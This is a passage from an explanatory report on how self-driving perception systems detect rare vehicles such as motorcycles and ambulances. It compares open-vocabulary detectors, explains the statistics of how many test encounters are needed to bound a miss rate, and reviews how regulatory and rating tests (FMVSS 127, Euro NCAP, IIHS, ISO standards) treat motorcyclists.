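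SemLT3D also contains four small sub-networks, called experts. For each possible object, it picks two of them according to how closely the object's features match CLIP's lists for the class names, so similar classes tend to share experts. A fifth expert processes every object.

The method builds on StreamPETR, an existing camera-only transformer. With a small image network, it raised mAP from 3.2 to 6.0 on the rarest classes and from 28.5 to 34.6 on the middle group, which includes motorcycles and bicycles, but lowered it from 53.3 to 50.9 on the common classes. Learning from CLIP alone raised mAP on the rarest classes to 5.8. Using only the experts lowered it to 2.3, or to 0.3 when the experts were chosen without using the class names.

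Vo and colleagues raised the score on the rarest classes to 20.8 with a larger pretrained image network. That is 8 points above BEVFusion with both sensors, which scores 12.8 on those classes but is still 13 points ahead on common ones. The 10-point lead they report is over the LiDAR-only version of BEVFusion. They give no StreamPETR result with the larger network, so it's unclear how much the CLIP training and the experts add.

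### Detectors prompted with words or pictures

OWLv2 and similar detectors can also work alone. A user types in the class names and gets boxes, without any training on driving data. Madan and colleagues tested several on nuImages, with these results:

| Detector | Labelled examples per class | AP, rarest classes | AP, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0 | 3.7 | 12.1 |
| GLIP | 0 | 8.4 | 17.0 |
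| MQ-GLIP, prompted with words and pictures | 10 | 10.3 | 21.4 |
| Winner of a 2024 competition | 10 | 20.2 | 45.4 |

Grounding DINO scores 48.3 on COCO's everyday photographs, four times its score on nuImages. Results in the competition improved quickly once teams worked on the problem, but the winning team did not publish its method.

The scores are low partly because driving datasets use common words in unusual ways. nuImages labels a lorry's cab and trailer separately, while a detector trained on web images puts one box around both and labels it a truck. The nuImages box for a bicycle includes the rider, so a box around the bicycle alone may overlap it too little to count as correct. Yang and colleagues also report that their pretrained models can confuse trucks with trailers, and they left out prompts for debris because OWLv2 produced too many false alarms.

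Pictures help show what a class name means, but the choice of pictures matters. With five examples per class, AP for pushchairs was 13.1 when Madan and colleagues chose the pictures at random and 18.5 when they chose the best-performing set, which showed larger and less hidden pushchairs. Missing labels can also do harm, because if a picture has labels only for motorcycles, ordinary training treats the cars in it as background. Accounting for the missing labels raised one detector's AP from 16.1 to 17.2.

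Ma, Hua and Kong (2025), in *AutoExpert*, went further and produced three-dimensional boxes without training on any. They gave a language model the dataset's instructions to annotators and had it suggest clearer class names, such as "law enforcement officer" for "police officer". They then retrained Grounding DINO on four to eight images per class and fitted boxes to the LiDAR points behind each detection. The table compares this method, using one LiDAR scan at a time, with the CenterPoint detector that Ma and colleagues trained on all the nuScenes labels:

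| Class | AP, CenterPoint with all labels | AP, pretrained models with 4 to 8 images |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 70.8 | 30.8 |
| Bicycle | 48.5 | 30.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Personal mobility device | 0.1 | 8.7 |

Pretrained models do slightly better on emergency vehicles and clearly better on scooters and similar devices, but far worse on classes with thousands of labelled boxes. The comparison is rough, because the scores may come from different recordings and Ma, Hua and Kong used 570 labelled frames to choose class names and settings. Still, pretrained models seem to be the better choice for the rarest vehicles, and ordinary training for motorcycles and bicycles.

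### Running time in a vehicle

The most accurate of these systems are too slow for a car. Yang and colleagues say FOMO-3D does not run in real time. Late fusion took 323 milliseconds per frame on one graphics card, the same as CenterPoint alone, because the two detectors run in parallel. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.5 metres in that time. Engineers could make these systems faster by optimizing the research code.

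*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) lists speeds of 3.2 for Grounding DINO, 8.5 for OWLv2 and 52.1 for YOLO-World, a smaller detector. The units appear to be images per second.

FOMO-3D cuts each camera image into two squares, so OWLv2 processes 12 squares for the six nuScenes cameras. This takes 1.4 seconds at 8.5 squares per second.

Smaller text-prompted detectors are fast partly because a car's list of classes doesn't change. YOLO-World processes the list once and stores the result in the network's weights, so the car doesn't have to run a text network while driving. *OV-DEIM* (2026) reports a real-time detector that beats Grounding DINO on LVIS, so fast detectors no longer have to give up much accuracy on ordinary photographs. That result doesn't show how well such a detector finds rare vehicles in traffic.

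The other option is to run the large model in a data centre and use its output to train a small detector for the car. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) recommends OWLv2 for this labelling and describes it as impractical to run on the vehicle. The small detector can inherit the large model's mistakes, for example by learning to ignore motorcycles that OWLv2 missed.

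### What a self-driving company has published

FOMO-3D comes from Waabi, a self-driving company, and the University of Toronto. Yang and colleagues consider it better suited to labelling recordings than to driving. They suggest that future work could distil large pretrained models like OWLv2 and Metric3Dv2 into smaller ones that run in real time, for use on the road. The paper is good evidence of what Waabi's researchers have tried, but not of what software the company's vehicles run.

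Outside researchers can compare their own detectors with FOMO-3D on nuScenes, because its recordings and labels are public. They can't do the same for the highway results, because those recordings belong to Waabi. Waabi's researchers also built the versions of the competing methods that they tested on the highway data.

Madan and colleagues point out that when a model has learned from the web, nobody can easily guarantee that it has never seen the images in a public test set. Their competition banned training on nuImages and nuScenes, but a ban is hard to enforce when a team keeps its method and data private, as the winner did. New recordings that have never been online would be a better test. Track tests like NHTSA's can't show whether a pretrained model helped, because they only test whether the finished car brakes for a motorcycle.

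## How much testing does a rare class need?

A new version of a detector can have a higher mAP than the old one and be much worse at finding motorcycles. On a ten-class benchmark, a fall of 30 points in the AP for motorcycles lowers mAP by only 3 points. If the other nine classes each gain 4 points, mAP still rises by 0.6 points. Engineers therefore need a separate result for each class, but rare classes have few test examples, which makes their results imprecise.

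### From 50 motorcycles to 5,000

Suppose a detector finds 45 of 50 motorcycles. Its measured recall is 90%, but a different 50 motorcycles would probably give a different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true recalls that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of motorcycles, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

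| Motorcycles found | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| 4,500 of 5,000 | 90% | 89% to 91% |

Comparing two classes also takes a lot of examples. If the true recall is 95% for cars and 90% for motorcycles, a test needs about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference.

If a detector misses a share m of motorcycles, the chance that it finds all n in a test of independent encounters is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate after a test with no misses. A detector that finds all 50 motorcycles could still have a miss rate of 6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 motorcycles if the detector misses none, 470 if it misses one, and 630 if it misses two.

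The detector also needs a true miss rate well below 1% to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, it would get through 300 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time.

For ambulances, 300 encounters is a lot, since nuScenes may contain only two. Driving past the same parked ambulance 300 times would show only that the detector finds that ambulance. The 3/n rule applies to real driving only if the test encounters are a fair sample of the ambulances, streets and weather the car will meet.

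### Forty frames of one motorcycle

Successive video frames of a motorcycle are not independent, because they show the same vehicle against nearly the same background. If the detector misses it in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

About 3,800 of the 12,617 motorcycle boxes in nuScenes are outside the training part. If each of those motorcycles stayed in view for a whole scene, giving 40 boxes, there would be only about 94 of them. The usual correction for repeated measurements is

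effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of frames per motorcycle and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same motorcycle. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,800 boxes are worth about 185 independent ones. At a recall of 90%, the interval is then 85% to 94%, instead of the 89% to 91% that one would get by treating every box as independent.

Even different motorcycles in one recording share a street, a camera and the weather, so the detector's results on them may not be independent. It is safer to resample whole recordings. A program draws recordings at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original test, then computes recall on that sample. It repeats both steps a thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

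### Distance, lighting and duration

Averages can hide failures within a class too. In this invented test, the overall recall for motorcycles is 94%:

| Conditions | Motorcycles | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, under 30 metres | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Day, 30 to 60 metres | 300 | 282 | 94% |
| Night, under 30 metres | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Night, 30 to 60 metres | 50 | 25 | 50% |

A car at highway speed needs to find motorcycles at 30 to 60 metres, and at night this detector misses half of them. Splitting the results requires more testing. Showing a miss rate below 1% in all four rows would take 1,200 motorcycles without a single miss.

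Testers should measure these figures at the confidence threshold the car uses, because AP does not depend on that threshold. They should report false alarms per hour alongside recall, because anyone can raise recall by lowering the threshold.

How long a miss lasts also matters. Say a camera takes 20 images per second and a motorcycle is in view for 20 seconds, or 400 frames. A detector that misses 40 of them has a recall of 90%, whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. A tracker can usually bridge a gap of one frame, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres. Forty frames in a row last two seconds, and the car travels 28 metres. If the car is 40 metres from a stopped motorcycle when the gap begins, it has 12 metres left when the gap ends, which is about the distance it needs to stop on a dry road with full braking and no delay.

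Engineers could therefore report the longest gap for each motorcycle, or the distance at which the detector first finds it and keeps finding it. Either measure gives one number per motorcycle, which also avoids counting the same motorcycle many times.

### Weighting misses by danger

Hierarchical AP is more lenient about wrong names, but it still treats a parked motorcycle and one directly in the car's path as equally important. Several researchers have proposed metrics that don't. The simplest give each object a weight w, based on its distance or the time until a collision:

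weighted recall = sum of w over the objects found / sum of w over all objects

Suppose each motorcycle's weight is 1 divided by its time to collision in seconds. One motorcycle is 2 seconds away and four are 20 seconds away, so the weights are 0.5 for the nearest and 0.05 for each of the others. A detector that misses only the nearest has an ordinary recall of 80% but a weighted recall of 0.2/0.7, or 29%.

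Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed in 2020 to measure how much the detector's errors change the car's plan. Their metric runs a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compares the probabilities it gives to each future position:

Σ P(true objects) × ln(P(true objects) / P(detected objects))

If the planner assigns braking a probability of 0.9 when the motorcycle is detected and 0.1 when it is missed, and driving on is the only other option, the penalty for missing the motorcycle is 1.76. The penalty is zero for missing a parked motorcycle that doesn't affect the plan.

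Both approaches depend on a prediction. A motorcycle waiting in a side street is not on a collision course until it pulls out, so a simple weighting by time to collision ignores it. A planner that learned from few motorcycles may react to them too little, and the metric would then penalize the detector too lightly for missing them. An average over all objects would still consist mostly of cars, so these metrics also need a separate result for each class.

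### Which vehicles the official tests include

The US braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, requires new light vehicles to react to an imminent crash with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The vehicle ahead in the tests is a dummy car, so a car can pass every test without ever braking for a motorcycle or a bicycle.

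Most manufacturers have to comply by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

UN Regulation 152, which covers cars and light vans in the European Union and many other countries but not in the United States, has no motorcycle test. It began with car and pedestrian tests, and a bicycle test came into force in September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of amendments, *UN R152*. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, a draft based on the UN text, refers to the same three scenarios.

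Motorcycles appear in the voluntary ratings. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, has four motorcyclist scenarios in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026):

| Scenario | Car's speed | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped ahead | 10 to 80 km/h | Standing still |
| Braking ahead | 30 to 130 km/h | One second ahead at the same speed, then brakes |
| Car turns across its path | 10 to 25 km/h | Oncoming at 30 to 80 km/h |
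| Paths cross at a junction | 20 to 80 km/h | Crossing at 20 to 80 km/h |

These scenarios supply 16 of the protocol's 60 points. The manufacturer first predicts how the car will perform at each combination of speeds and positions. Euro NCAP then picks a few combinations at random, leaving out those where the manufacturer predicted failure, and a laboratory tests them. The laboratory normally runs 22 tests for motorcyclists. If all 22 match the predictions, the manufacturer could still be wrong about 13% of the combinations.

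IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025) requires three runs at each speed and position. By the same arithmetic, a car that avoids the motorcycle in all three could still hit it in up to 63% of such runs. If the car avoids it in all 18 motorcycle runs, that bound falls to 15%, assuming the speeds and positions are equally difficult. Track tests are a good way to find a car that fails regularly, but they have too few runs to show that a miss rate is as low as 1%.

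IIHS tests only in daylight and dry weather, and Euro NCAP does the same in its regular motorcyclist tests. Both of the July 2022 motorcyclist deaths happened in the dark.

### Three video clips of a moped

Euro NCAP gives points for detecting other types of vehicle, such as vans and trucks in place of cars, mopeds in place of motorcycles, and e-scooters in place of bicycles. The manufacturer supplies evidence of this from real traffic instead of laboratory tests. Under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), the evidence includes at least three video clips of three to five seconds for each kind of road user.

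Three clips chosen by the manufacturer can't establish an upper limit on the miss rate. The template has spaces for detection rates and false alarms, but manufacturers can leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP asks whether the manufacturer made reasonable efforts to validate the system, but sets no minimum detection rate.

Under the protocol's formula, vans and trucks are also worth only about 0.3 of the 60 points, mopeds 0.2 and e-scooters 0.1. A manufacturer that cared only about its star rating would have little reason to collect thousands of pictures of mopeds.

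### What the ISO standards require

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover the development work that track tests can't check. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a detector overlooking an overturned truck. Engineers following the standard look for "triggering conditions", such as an unusual vehicle at dusk, that could lead to dangerous behaviour.

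The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers test and reduce known hazards and search for unknown ones through driving, simulation and analysis. They must also set a criterion for acceptable risk and show that the system meets it. The standard doesn't specify a recall for motorcycles or a number of test encounters, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend both.

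ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to machine learning in road vehicles. Developers who follow it treat a dataset much like any other safety-related part. They derive requirements for the data from the system's safety requirements, check whether the data meets them, and keep test data separate from training data. For a motorcycle detector, this could mean listing the types of motorcycle, distances and lighting conditions the data must cover, then counting the examples of each.

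Such a list could reveal, for example, a shortage of bicycles at night that an overall count of bicycles would hide. But neither document sets a minimum count, and a manufacturer can follow both and still have a poor list. Outsiders rarely see the resulting safety arguments, so they can't easily tell how carefully companies treat rare vehicles.

### Do standard dummies invite tuning?

Test laboratories use a few standard dummies so that results are comparable. Euro NCAP's dummy motorcycle resembles a common mid-sized model without a fairing. If an engineer trained a detector on pictures of that dummy, the car would do better in the test, but it might not get better at detecting a scooter or a touring motorcycle with luggage.

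Some evidence suggests that carmakers design for the tests. In 2020, a representative of the carmakers' association OICA told a UN working group that the group's draft bicycle test included speeds too low for existing cars to handle, even cars that met the corresponding rating tests. Covering those speeds would require sensors with a wider field of view, according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. In NHTSA's tests, the Corolla's results also depended on which manufacturer's dummy motorcycle it faced, though that doesn't prove that Toyota tuned the car for the tests.

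The best evidence that automatic braking systems were not tuned narrowly to a test comes from the old IIHS test, which used only a dummy car, at 20 and 40 km/h. Those conditions matched less than 3% of the relevant police-reported crashes. Yet studies cited by IIHS found that cars with automatic braking had 34% to 50% fewer rear-end crashes, so the systems clearly prevented many crashes outside the test conditions. They worked less well for motorcycles, which the test did not include.

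Adding motorcycles to a test therefore probably helps real motorcyclists, even if some of the improvement is specific to the dummy. Euro NCAP chooses speeds and positions at random, which makes it harder to tune a car to one exact run, and its laboratories also vary details such as the angle of the motorcycle. The European Commission proposed letting testers under Regulation 152 check that a car doesn't unreasonably change its braking strategy outside the test conditions, but GlobalAutoRegs lists that proposal as superseded.

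A laboratory could keep a private set of 20 dummies, including scooters, motorcycles with luggage and motorcycles with two riders, and test each car with a few chosen at random. If cars did much worse with these than with the standard dummy, the difference would show how much a good rating depends on the standard dummy.
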